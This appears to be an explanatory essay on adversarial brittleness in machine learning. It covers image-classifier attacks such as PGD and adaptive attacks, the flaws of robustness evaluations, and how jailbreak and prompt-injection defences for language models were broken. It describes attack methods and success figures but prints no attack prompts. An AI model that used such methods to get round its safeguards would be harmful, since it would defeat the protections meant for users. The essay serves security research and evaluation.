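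In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined a machine learning product with millions of users and compared securing such systems with securing conventional software. Security engineers isolate the parts of a program and test each one on its corner cases, but a learning system can't be divided into parts smaller than the model, which is too complex to test this way. Engineers also make programs reject invalid inputs, but often no one can define an invalid photograph. Publishing a program's design helps outsiders find its flaws, but publishing a network's weights also gives attackers the gradients they need to construct attacks. Patching the product was slow too, because other software relied on the old model's pattern of outputs and the company had to run both versions side by side. Exploitable flaws therefore often persisted for long periods.

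The difference is one of degree, since large programs are also hard to understand, as Evtimov and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that attackers with full knowledge of the system rarely succeeded at the first attempt. Attackers can't find the failures just by inspecting the system either, so defenders have some time to notice repeated attempts.

Understanding a system would not be enough to make it robust. Anyone can read the weights of the classifier that tells 3s from 7s and calculate the worst attack exactly, yet the classifier still fails 99% of the time under attack. Poor understanding explains why developers cannot tell when they have finished repairing a network, but not why the network was brittle in the first place.

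### Tracing failures to internal features

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, have recently begun to connect the two problems. Many of them think that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal values, and that it packs in more features than that space has dimensions. They call this superposition. The directions can't all be at right angles, so they overlap. When the network reads off the strength of feature j, it gets

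aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where aⱼ is the true strength, the sum runs over all the other features, and vⱼ · vᵢ measures how much the directions of features j and i overlap. An ordinary image activates few features, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many unrelated features slightly, each in the direction that helps, and the sum becomes large. This is the arithmetic of the linear explanation again, with internal features in place of pixels.

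Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that had to represent 100 features with only 20 internal units. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition, so the influence ran both ways. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, because nobody has a way to adjust superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness. Versions trained to resist attack showed less superposition by an indirect measure. They also found that attacked images activated 2.8 times as many features as normal ones in the last stage of the network.

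In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) went further and predicted the best attacks on toy networks from the weights alone. Their predictions closely matched the attacks that a standard search found (a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical and random directions score 0). Attacks transferred only 5% of the time between networks that had arranged their features differently, but 98% of the time when the training data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. With as many dimensions as categories, the features no longer overlapped, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

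The predictions were weaker for image classifiers. An attack that makes a network mistake a truck for a car also changes its scores for other classes, such as horses and ships. Stevinson and colleagues tried to predict these side effects from the weights of the final layer. When they forced a CIFAR-10 classifier to pass everything through two dimensions, their predictions correlated at 0.89 with the actual effects, but the classifier's accuracy on normal images was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause brittleness but not necessary.

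This is a partial exception to the rule that nobody can predict a network's failures from its weights. In toy networks, researchers can now predict an attack before searching for it. In realistic classifiers, they can predict some of a known attack's effects on the other categories, but they are still far from being able to list the images that will fail or repair the cause.

### Which causes better training could address

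If the linear explanation is right, better training should reduce brittleness, at least in deep networks. A deep network can be trained to keep its output constant around each training image while still giving different answers to different images, which a weighted sum cannot do. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* therefore called for training methods that produce more stable behaviour around each example. It also warned that "Models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb", and reported that the networks tested with enough nonlinearity to resist attacks fitted even their training data badly.

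If non-robust features cause the brittleness, more ordinary training should not help much, because it rewards the network for using them. Developers would have to penalise those features, and might lose some accuracy on normal images because the features help predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple problem where this loss is unavoidable. They also describe a problem where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but only robust training finds it.

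The proofs about gradient training are mildly encouraging. They show that robust networks exist in the cases they cover and that the usual method misses them, so a different method might not. (Whether robust solutions exist for every problem is a question for other theorems.)

The quirks of individual networks may be the easiest to reduce. Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when they shift slightly, raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% against input changes of 1/255. Accuracy stayed below 1% against changes of 8/255, where attacks exploit shared patterns, so testing only the smaller changes would have missed the larger problem.

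If superposition is a main cause of brittleness, training can make a network more robust only by giving up some of the capacity gained by packing features together, as Gorton and Lewis argue. A larger network could spare this capacity more easily, but ordinary training discourages overlap only on typical inputs, and the network may use the extra capacity to represent more features.

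## How is brittleness measured, and why do tests overstate robustness?

To test whether a new training method has made a classifier less brittle, researchers have to estimate the classifier's worst-case behavior. Random samples rarely contain the worst inputs, so researchers have to search for them. Many times, they have searched badly, found few failures, and wrongly concluded that the classifier was robust.

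### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within a set limit. In symbols, it is the average over the test inputs x, with correct labels y, of

min 1[f(x′) = y], over every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

The bracket equals 1 if the classifier f is right and 0 if it is wrong, so an image counts only if no permitted alteration fools the classifier. Nobody can check every alteration. A 32-by-32-pixel image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can change by up to 8 brightness steps in either direction, the number of permitted versions has about 3,780 digits.

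Testers therefore search, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). They start from the image, or from a random point close to it, and repeat

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

Here ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, the sign keeps only "up" or "down" for each colour value, and η is the size of the step. P brings any value beyond the limit back within it. After perhaps 100 steps, the tester checks whether the classifier's answer has changed.

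PGD can fail without any visible sign. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many failures to a badly chosen step size or to the usual loss function. When a classifier is extremely confident, that loss becomes so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's internal scores by a large constant can therefore make the network look robust without changing any of its answers. Croce and Hein got a much more accurate measurement of one published classifier just by dividing its scores by a constant.

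Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, now the standard test suite. It runs four attacks on each image: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the gap was more than 10 percentage points. They recommended it as the minimum test for any new defence but did not consider it conclusive.

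Even a perfect measurement of robust accuracy would cover only one kind of change, up to one size limit. A classifier that withstands small changes to every pixel may still fail when someone rotates the picture. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the robustness gained from adversarial training does not carry over to other threat models. As a partial remedy, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success against the size of the permitted change. Other researchers report the average size of the smallest change that fools the model.

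### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change can alter a model's answer on a given input. In 2019, exact proofs were feasible only for fairly small networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter got round this in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) by building a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs them all through the old classifier and returns the most common answer.

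Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Let pA be the probability of the most common answer and pB that of the runner-up. The new classifier's answer cannot change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, then R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

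The formula works because an attacker who changes the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, and most of the votes stay the same. With two categories, Cohen and colleagues prove that a change of size d can reduce the winner's share of the votes to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). That share stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is again 1.16 in the example. The proof makes no assumptions about the original classifier, so it applies to a network of any size.

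The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. A radius of 1.16 covers turning one value from fully dark to fully bright. But if an attacker spreads the change evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 photograph, the radius covers less than one brightness step out of 255 per value. The attacks in the previous section used 4 or 8 steps. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* says that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see.

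On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier that got 67% of ordinary images right. Adding more noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12% with a classifier that got 44% of ordinary images right. Each certificate required 100,000 noisy copies of the image, took 110 seconds, and had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

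A certificate also applies only to the image it was computed for. Carlini and colleagues contrast this with a proof about a cryptographic algorithm, which covers all inputs. A user could certify each new image, but if someone has already altered it, the certificate may prove only that the wrong answer is stable.

### What a failed attack proves

For any classifier and limit,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

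If a certificate covers 20% of the images and the best known attack leaves 60% correctly classified, the true robust accuracy could be anywhere between the two. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that computing the exact value is NP-hard in most practical cases, so no known method is always fast. The 60% is an upper bound, which a better attack can only lower. The common mistake is to treat it as a lower bound and assume the classifier would get at least 60% of the images right against any attack.

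As with the PDF detectors of 2013, an attack can fail because it is weak rather than because the model is robust. A defence can cause this by accident. If it rounds pixel values or adds a step with no usable gradient, PGD has no gradient to follow, even though just as many inputs still fool the model. Researchers call this gradient masking. Signs of it include attacks that ignore gradients beating attacks that use them, attacks getting weaker with more steps, and accuracy staying above the level of guessing when the attacker may change the image without limit.

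The better test is an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack designed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model. The paper also recommends combining the results of different attacks image by image. If one attack fools the model on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, the model has 50% accuracy against each attack but 0% against an attacker who can try both.

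Adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken published defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* recounts how they defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and then seven of the nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted in 2018. Defences kept failing even after adaptive testing became common. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined 13 recent defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

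Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the 13 defences. Many of the original tests had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences. This is also the main reason to be cautious about AutoAttack scores on unusual defences.

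Reports of broken defences could mislead if the attackers picked easy targets. Tramèr and colleagues chose their 13 defences to cover a variety of ideas and reported on all of them, so they did not keep only the successes. In the AutoAttack tests, however, about three quarters of the classifiers came within 10 points of their published scores. Adversarial training has also survived repeated testing, though with limits that a later section describes.

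### One changed character

In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini described a defence that had recently appeared at IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference. The defended classifier got 92% of ordinary images right. An attack is supposed to lower accuracy, but when he ran the one supplied with the paper, accuracy rose to 100% on the images he tried. He then changed one character of the test code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

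The written account, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024), identifies the defence as SABRE and gives the final figure as 4%. The one-character change was the last of four breaks. Carlini first changed one line that had been replacing a useful gradient with a poor estimate, and robust accuracy fell to 0%. SABRE's creators responded with a step that rounded the pixel values, which their paper had not mentioned. A bug in this step made the gradient point away from the adversarial examples, and Carlini broke the defence again with another small edit. SABRE's creators then released two more versions, and Carlini broke both.

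SABRE's published results contained clear signs of a flawed evaluation. The paper reported nearly 93% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by half of the full range, which is enough to turn every picture into the same grey square. The conference accepted the paper despite this problem. GPT-4 identified it when Carlini gave the model a screenshot of the paper and a checklist of common evaluation mistakes.

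Carlini called this an anecdote with a sample size of one. He acknowledged the objection that a field should be judged by its best work, and answered it with a chart showing that the best robust accuracy had levelled off. SABRE worried him because researchers know more about testing image classifiers than about testing anything else in adversarial machine learning.

### Attack success rates for language models

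Testers of language models usually report an attack success rate. They take a list of harmful requests, attack the model on each one, and count the share for which it gives harmful help. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that this is a share of goals achieved, not of attempts that work, so it depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

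1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With a 1% chance per try, this comes to about 63% after 100 tries and 98% after 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues took the figure of 392 from a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack's rate was based on the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the established attack got only one answer. To see how much repetition achieves by itself, Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. With 50 tries each, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had scored 88% on that model.

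The formula can also mislead, because some requests are much easier to get through than others. Imagine two models that each comply with 1% of requests on the first attempt. The first has a 1% chance of complying on each attempt, whatever the request. The second always complies with one request in a hundred and never with the others. After 100 attempts at each request, the first will have complied with about 63% of the requests, and the second still with only 1%. A tester who makes one attempt per request cannot tell the two models apart.

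Since free text has no single correct label, someone also has to decide which answers count as harmful. Testers usually ask another language model to be the judge, which introduces errors of its own. If α is the true success rate, t is the share of harmful answers the judge catches, and w is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, the measured rate will on average be

tα + w(1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models are equally vulnerable, with a true rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies about 80% of each model's answers. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge wrongly flags more harmless answers from one model and misses more harmful answers from the other.

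False alarms also add up over repeated tries. Suppose a judge wrongly flags a random 2% of harmless answers, and the model never gives a harmful one. After 100 tries per request, the attack will seem to have succeeded on about 87% of requests.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges' verdicts with 6,642 human-verified labels for answers that four models had given under attack. The judges were often little better than chance, and their mistakes inflated the reported success of many attacks. However, people labelled only answers that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges would presumably have been more accurate on all answers.

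So tests of language models can also understate robustness. But judges can also overstate it by missing harmful answers. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) altered the answers of attacked models, and some judges then classified 100% of the harmful ones as safe. When only the style changed, the share of harmful answers that judges missed rose by up to 24 percentage points.

The list of requests can be faulty as well. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that one study had treated as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that complying with one would clearly break the rules, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. The study had reported its highest jailbreak success rate in this category.

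### Twelve defences, tested again

Tests have overstated the robustness of language model defences, as they did with image defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including special instructions to the model, extra training and separate filters. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against one prompt injection defence rose from 2% to 96%, and one of the more resistant filters still let through 71% of attacks.

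The earlier tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose search methods with small budgets. A developer who trains a model to refuse the attacks on a public list learns little about how it handles other attacks. Nasr and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. They judged testing to be worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier.

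The researchers checked every success by hand, so a careless judge cannot explain the result. But they gave the attacker a lot of computing power and, in some tests, information that an outsider might not have, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They also accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attackers. The 12 results therefore refute the original claims of near-perfect robustness, but the defences may still make attacks harder.

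### Is progress still measurable?

The 2026 version of the position paper by Rando and colleagues, from the machine learning conference ICML, is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. It argues that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Attacks that elicit harmful output are harder to define because "harmful" has no formal meaning. Even people have trouble judging it, since non-experts cannot tell whether dangerous instructions would work. It is also unclear which attacks should count. A user who asks a model to repeat a harmful text has technically obtained harmful output, but has learned nothing new.

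These problems are harder to solve for text. An attacker can change a pixel value slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, but there is nothing halfway between two words. Automated search for attacks is therefore slow and unreliable, and people often find the strongest ones. This also makes defense harder, because effective adversarial training depends on generating strong attacks automatically.

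A model that refuses every request would get a perfect safety score, so testers also have to measure how useful it remains. A defence built on a filter similar to the judge that grades the answers may score well because both miss the same harmful ones. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which can make an experiment impossible to repeat.

Schwinn and colleagues, who reached a similar view independently, add that one of the best checks on image attacks does not work for language models. An attacker who may change an image without limit must succeed, so if the attack fails, the test is broken. Automated attacks on language models already have no such limit, yet they often fail even when the model has no special defence. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that the model is robust. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) likewise finds bias and noise at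 each stage of testing, and argues that faulty tests have slowed progress by making it hard to tell which defences work.

These papers differ more in their remedies than in their diagnosis. Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to study one type of harm at a time, using open models and shared benchmarks, and see the move to language models as a chance for a fresh start. Rando and colleagues also favour narrow, well-defined problems for scientific work, but think demonstrating attacks on real products is still worthwhile when the possible harm is clear.

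One argument on the other side is that preventing jailbreaks may be easier than classifying images. A classifier must label some pictures "guacamole" and not others, whereas a language model should never give instructions for building a bomb, whoever asks. Rando and colleagues reply that a person can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, so it is hard even to define what the model must never output. Another argument is that text gives an attacker far fewer options than an image with a million adjustable values. Asked about this after his talk, Carlini agreed that it might make the problem much easier, but he was more worried that nobody would be able to tell if someone had solved it.

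However, the position paper's title is stronger than its argument. If poor tests make it impossible to confirm progress, they also make it hard to show that there has been none. The paper's claim that attackers can still get harmful output from most models is firmer, but it is compatible with a large increase in the effort needed to find these failures.

### Measuring the effort

Effort is therefore worth measuring directly, most simply as the time an expert needs to find an attack and what that time costs. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model. Measures of time and cost are easy to understand, and a later section gives some for deployed models. But they depend heavily on the expert, and one lucky idea can shorten the work from a month to an afternoon.

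Public competitions make testing less dependent on one person. Nasr and colleagues held one with more than 500 participants, who together broke every defence they faced. On a selected set of cases, the participants succeeded 100% of the time and an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The gap shows how much a purely automated test can miss, but it does not show that a typical person is better than the program, because it compares a whole crowd with one program.

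A bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who finds an attack. A paid bounty proves that a weakness exists and gives a rough idea of its price. An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret, because the attack may be difficult to find or the reward may be too small to attract the people who could find it.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring an attacker's effort in computation. Cryptographers rate a system by its "work factor", the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it. A success rate does not measure this effort. If an attack breaks one model on the first attempt and another only on the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts gives a success rate of 100% for both.

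Their alternative is a curve. For each number of steps λ that the attacker may take, they plot the share of requests that have succeeded by then, R(λ), against the average computation spent per request, C(λ). They summarise the curve in two ways. The first is the computation needed to reach 50% risk,

C₅₀ = the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) ≥ 0.5

which they set to infinity if the attack never gets that far. The second, average efficiency, is the area under the curve divided by the total computation, and it is higher when an attack achieves most of its success early.

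The curves show differences that a single success rate would hide. For one open model with 8 billion parameters, three standard attacks needed about 521, 80 and 41 trillion operations to reach 50% risk, a nearly 13-fold difference. An attacker would choose the attack that needs the least computation, so a developer who tested only the one that needs the most would greatly overestimate the model's robustness. Extra safety training on another model increased the computation needed for two attacks but made the third more successful. Within a single model, the computation needed also differed by up to five times between types of harm.

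This method can also overstate robustness if the attacks are weak. Ehghaghi and colleagues used three existing attacks, with at most ten steps each, and did not adapt them to particular defences. A capable attacker might need much less computation, so C₅₀ is an upper bound. They also relied on an automated judge, and measuring computation leaves out the human thought that goes into inventing an attack.

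Researchers also disagree about whether a system is secure if attacks on it are expensive but still work. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that making attacks expensive could protect a system as effectively as making them fail, because real attackers have budgets and care about the return. Nasr and colleagues reply in effect that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours should not count as secure in the way that cryptography is, where an attack would take more computation than anyone can perform. The most demanding of the three attacks took one graphics processor about one to three minutes per request, far less computation than breaking cryptography would take.

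Which view is right depends on the attacker. A few dollars per attempt may deter a spammer who needs millions of successes, but not someone who needs only one. The curve describes only the first finder's costs for a universal jailbreak, because others can then reuse it.

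## Who expects brittleness to decline, and why?

Because the tests are so unreliable, people who know the same evidence can still disagree widely about whether brittleness will decline. Most hold one of five views, or a mixture. FAR.AI has published arguments for four of them, and its chief executive has changed his mind about part of the question.

### Competence will remove it

Machine learning systems may be easy to fool because they don't really understand anything. If a program labels a cat as guacamole after a change too small for people to see, it presumably never had the concept of a cat. In *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2019), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell took such failures as evidence that machines lack a humanlike understanding of situations. In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), she suggested that this lack of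 understanding may explain why AI systems are unreliable more generally.

If she is right, we would not expect a system that did understand to fail in this way. FAR.AI's 2023 essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, considers the possibility that current systems offer only a "facsimile of intelligence", and that many of these problems will go away once systems are truly intelligent. Its example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person but has trouble with positions that need careful counting. Perhaps it is more remarkable that such a program usually wins than that opponents can fool it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) adds that the brain's sensory systems are robust, so engineers might learn how they work and copy them.

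People who share this diagnosis disagree about what would fix the problem. Xander Davies attacks models for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests them. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), he recalled that when he entered the field, people commonly believed that slightly smarter models would understand the situation well enough that nobody could get harmful help from them. Mitchell, by contrast, doubts that deeper networks and larger datasets will be enough by themselves, so a very large model that is still brittle would not surprise her. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) also rejects the idea that scale alone solves the problem.

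Ilyas and colleagues give a reason to doubt the diagnosis. If networks fail because they use patterns that do help predict the label, better prediction would not by itself stop them from using those patterns. Developers would have to build human standards of similarity into training.

Go programs that can beat every person have still lost to tricks that an amateur would see through, as a later section describes. These losses are evidence against this view. Its supporters can reasonably reply that a Go program is competent only at Go and that more general systems will be different. But if they give the same reply after every failure, "truly competent" comes to mean "not brittle" and nothing could count against the view. A fair test would set the standard of competence in advance, then check whether systems that meet it resist attack without special defences.

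### The science will settle

In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier compared research on attacking machine learning to the study of code-breaking in the 1990s. Attacks came easily then too, and researchers broke new defences soon after publication. The science settled down as researchers came to understand how attack and defence interact, and he expected the same to happen in machine learning. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced adversarial attacks on their products in the previous three years, but he did not think such attacks would be the norm in future.

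In Schneier's account, brittleness declines until it is no longer the weakest part of the system, and the ordinary software around the model then becomes the main security problem. Someone who wants a classifier to mistake a turtle for a gun could break into the computer and swap the two labels, which is much easier than designing a special texture and would work even on a perfectly robust model. Attackers usually get round encryption by breaking into the computer too. Even ciphers that academics call broken remain usable, because breaking the mathematics again and again is harder.

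He still thought robust models were worth having because of how attacks scale. An eavesdropper who can break a cipher can collect everyone's messages and decode them later, but a hacker has to break into one computer at a time and so has to choose targets. Attacks on machine learning fall somewhere in between. They are safer for the attacker than a break-in, because the attacker uses the system as intended, and potentially easier to repeat. A robust model would force attackers back to breaking into computers one at a time.

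Schneier himself acknowledged that machine learning is nowhere near as mathematically sound as cryptography, which weakens the comparison. A later section tests the comparison against the history of both fields. His more recent writing is more pessimistic, including an August 2025 post titled *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*. Willison (2025) quotes an essay by Schneier and Barath Raghavan that, like the NCSC, traces prompt injection to the design of language models: "Security requires boundaries, but LLMs dissolve boundaries." Memory makes this worse because an agent that keeps its history also keeps any attack hidden in it, while clearing the history removes context the agent needs. According to Evron's *Are AI Agents Compromised By Design?*, Schneier and Raghavan conclude that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three.

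Schneier may not have abandoned his prediction, because the newer essay is about agents, and a settled science can include the finding that a particular design is unsafe. But he now places the weakness in the model, whereas in 2020 he expected it to end up in the surrounding software. If he was right in 2020, more defences should survive years of attack as time passes, and attackers should turn to conventional hacking. Most of the 12 language model defences that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2025 failed, which suggests that the field had not settled by then.

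### Robustness has to be bought

After two years of attacking leading models, Davies concluded that some had become harder to break mainly because of effort and investment, rather than greater intelligence. Companies had paid for extra training and for separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reaches the same conclusion, having found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) similarly concludes that security now depends on developers' choices rather than on the limits of the technology. It found that some leading models cost over a hundred times more to break than others, and that every weakness it identified was of a known type that other developers already defended against.

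The best evidence for this view is that a single model's safeguards can hold for hours against requests about biological weapons but fail within minutes on other harmful subjects. The model's capability and the state of the science are the same in both cases, but the developer has worked much harder on biology. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a summer 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's co-founder and chief executive Adam Gleave says that all the developers started with biology and that safeguards take about a year of refinement to become reasonably robust.

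Effort may not explain the whole gap between subjects, because some may be easier to defend than others. UK AISI points out that a type of misuse is easier to block when the knowledge it requires has few innocent uses, and Gleave thinks the line between harmful and harmless requests is clearer in biology than in chemistry.

If this view is right, progress will be uneven, and brittleness will remain wherever nobody pays to reduce it. A model that resisted experts without any special defences would count against this view, as would one that stayed as easy to break as a neglected model despite years of heavy spending on its defences. The evidence so far shows that spending makes models take longer to break. UK AISI had broken every system it had tested by December 2025, so nobody yet knows whether any amount of spending can produce a model that experts never break.

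### Attackers gain as much as defenders

Better machine learning also improves the tools for attacking it. FAR.AI therefore argued in a 2023 essay that, without detailed knowledge of how the technology will develop, it is natural to assume that the balance between attack and defence will stay the same. Attacks from 2020 probably won't work on the systems of 2040, but newer attacks may well work.

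Each time developers improved their defences, Davies's team came up with more sophisticated attacks, and he thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes a game of "cat and mouse" in which developers keep updating models against newly discovered attacks. The final report, in a passage quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology*, says that a better understanding of models' internals has advanced both attacks and defences "without a clear winner".

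Other people expect brittleness to persist because of how language models are built. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports this concession from a company that would benefit from a solution. In June 2026 security researcher Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem, in a talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). Their argument doesn't depend on attackers keeping pace with defenses, but it would no longer hold if someone built a useful model that reliably separated instructions from data.

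A rise in the difficulty of attacks would refute the idea of a fixed balance only if it kept outpacing improvements in attackers' tools and budgets. If a jailbreak takes ten times as much work as it used to, but new tools let an attacker work ten times as fast, it still takes the same amount of time. A single defence that stayed public for years and withstood well-funded attackers would also be strong evidence against this view. In 2023 FAR.AI knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial problem that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack.

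### Brittle technology is not mature

Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, treats brittleness as a sign that the technology is immature. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), she defines brittleness as an inability to adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. This definition covers both snow on lane markings and stickers on a stop sign, and most of her examples involve distribution shift without an attacker.

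She attributes the problem to machine learning doing only bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from sensory input. People also reason top-down, using expectations to fill in what they can't see, so a driver can recognise a stop sign partly hidden by a branch. She ranks driving tasks from least to most uncertain: keeping in lane, stopping at a sign, recognising a half-hidden sign, and making sense of several signs that contradict each other. Machine learning does well at the tasks with the least uncertainty.

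In Las Vegas in 2017, a lorry driver reversed slowly towards a driverless shuttle, expecting it to back up as a human driver would. The shuttle had no rule for this situation and could not drive in reverse, and the two vehicles collided. Engineers usually respond to such failures by collecting more examples, but Cummings doubts that they can ever collect enough, since each new sensor or condition requires more. She also doubts that adding hand-written rules to machine learning would help, because neither method handles uncertainty well. She expects no real breakthrough until someone finds a way for computers to reason about context and causes.

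To judge maturity, she uses a nine-level scale that NASA developed for new technology. A technology reaches level 6 when a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, and level 7 when it has worked in a realistic one, which for a car means all the weather and roads it will encounter. She put self-driving cars at level 6 in 2021 because they had performed impressively in demonstrations in Arizona and California but were unreliable in rain, snow and low sun. A system is only as mature as its least mature part. Boeing's 737 had been flying for over fifty years and was at level 9, but she estimated that the new control software in the 737 MAX was at level 5 or 6.

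Cummings wants companies and regulators to agree on tests showing that a system has reached level 7 before the public can use it. She also wants substantial human oversight of AI in any safety-critical system. She does not demand perfection, and thinks slow shuttles in protected areas may be well worth having. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) likewise says machine learning brings enough uncertainty to require new approaches.

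If a technology counts as mature only once it is no longer brittle, brittleness declines with maturity by definition. Cummings's testable claim is that brittle systems can't safely work without close human supervision. A long record of safe driving in ordinary traffic and weather, with no person ready to take over, would count against it. Waymo's cars now drive around San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, which goes well beyond the demonstrations she described in 2021. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, she answered by citing a power cut there, when the cars stopped to wait for their remote operators and gridlocked the city. That is evidence that they still depend on people, although stopping is much safer than driving on.

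### Before transformative AI, after it, or never

In a 2023 essay, FAR.AI assigned probabilities to people solving adversarial robustness before transformative AI, after it, or never. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

It set a low bar by counting the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. An attacker might still be able to trick an AI into giving up 10% more in every trade, or to divert most of its resources for a while. This would be acceptable as long as it did no permanent harm and attackers eventually ran out of such tricks.

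The essay gave a 20% chance to a solution before transformative AI. The solution might come from a sudden insight, or robustness might improve gradually alongside capability. Pre-training, for example, already makes image classifiers more robust. But progress over the previous decade had been limited, so people who expected transformative AI soon had little reason to hope for a solution before it arrived.

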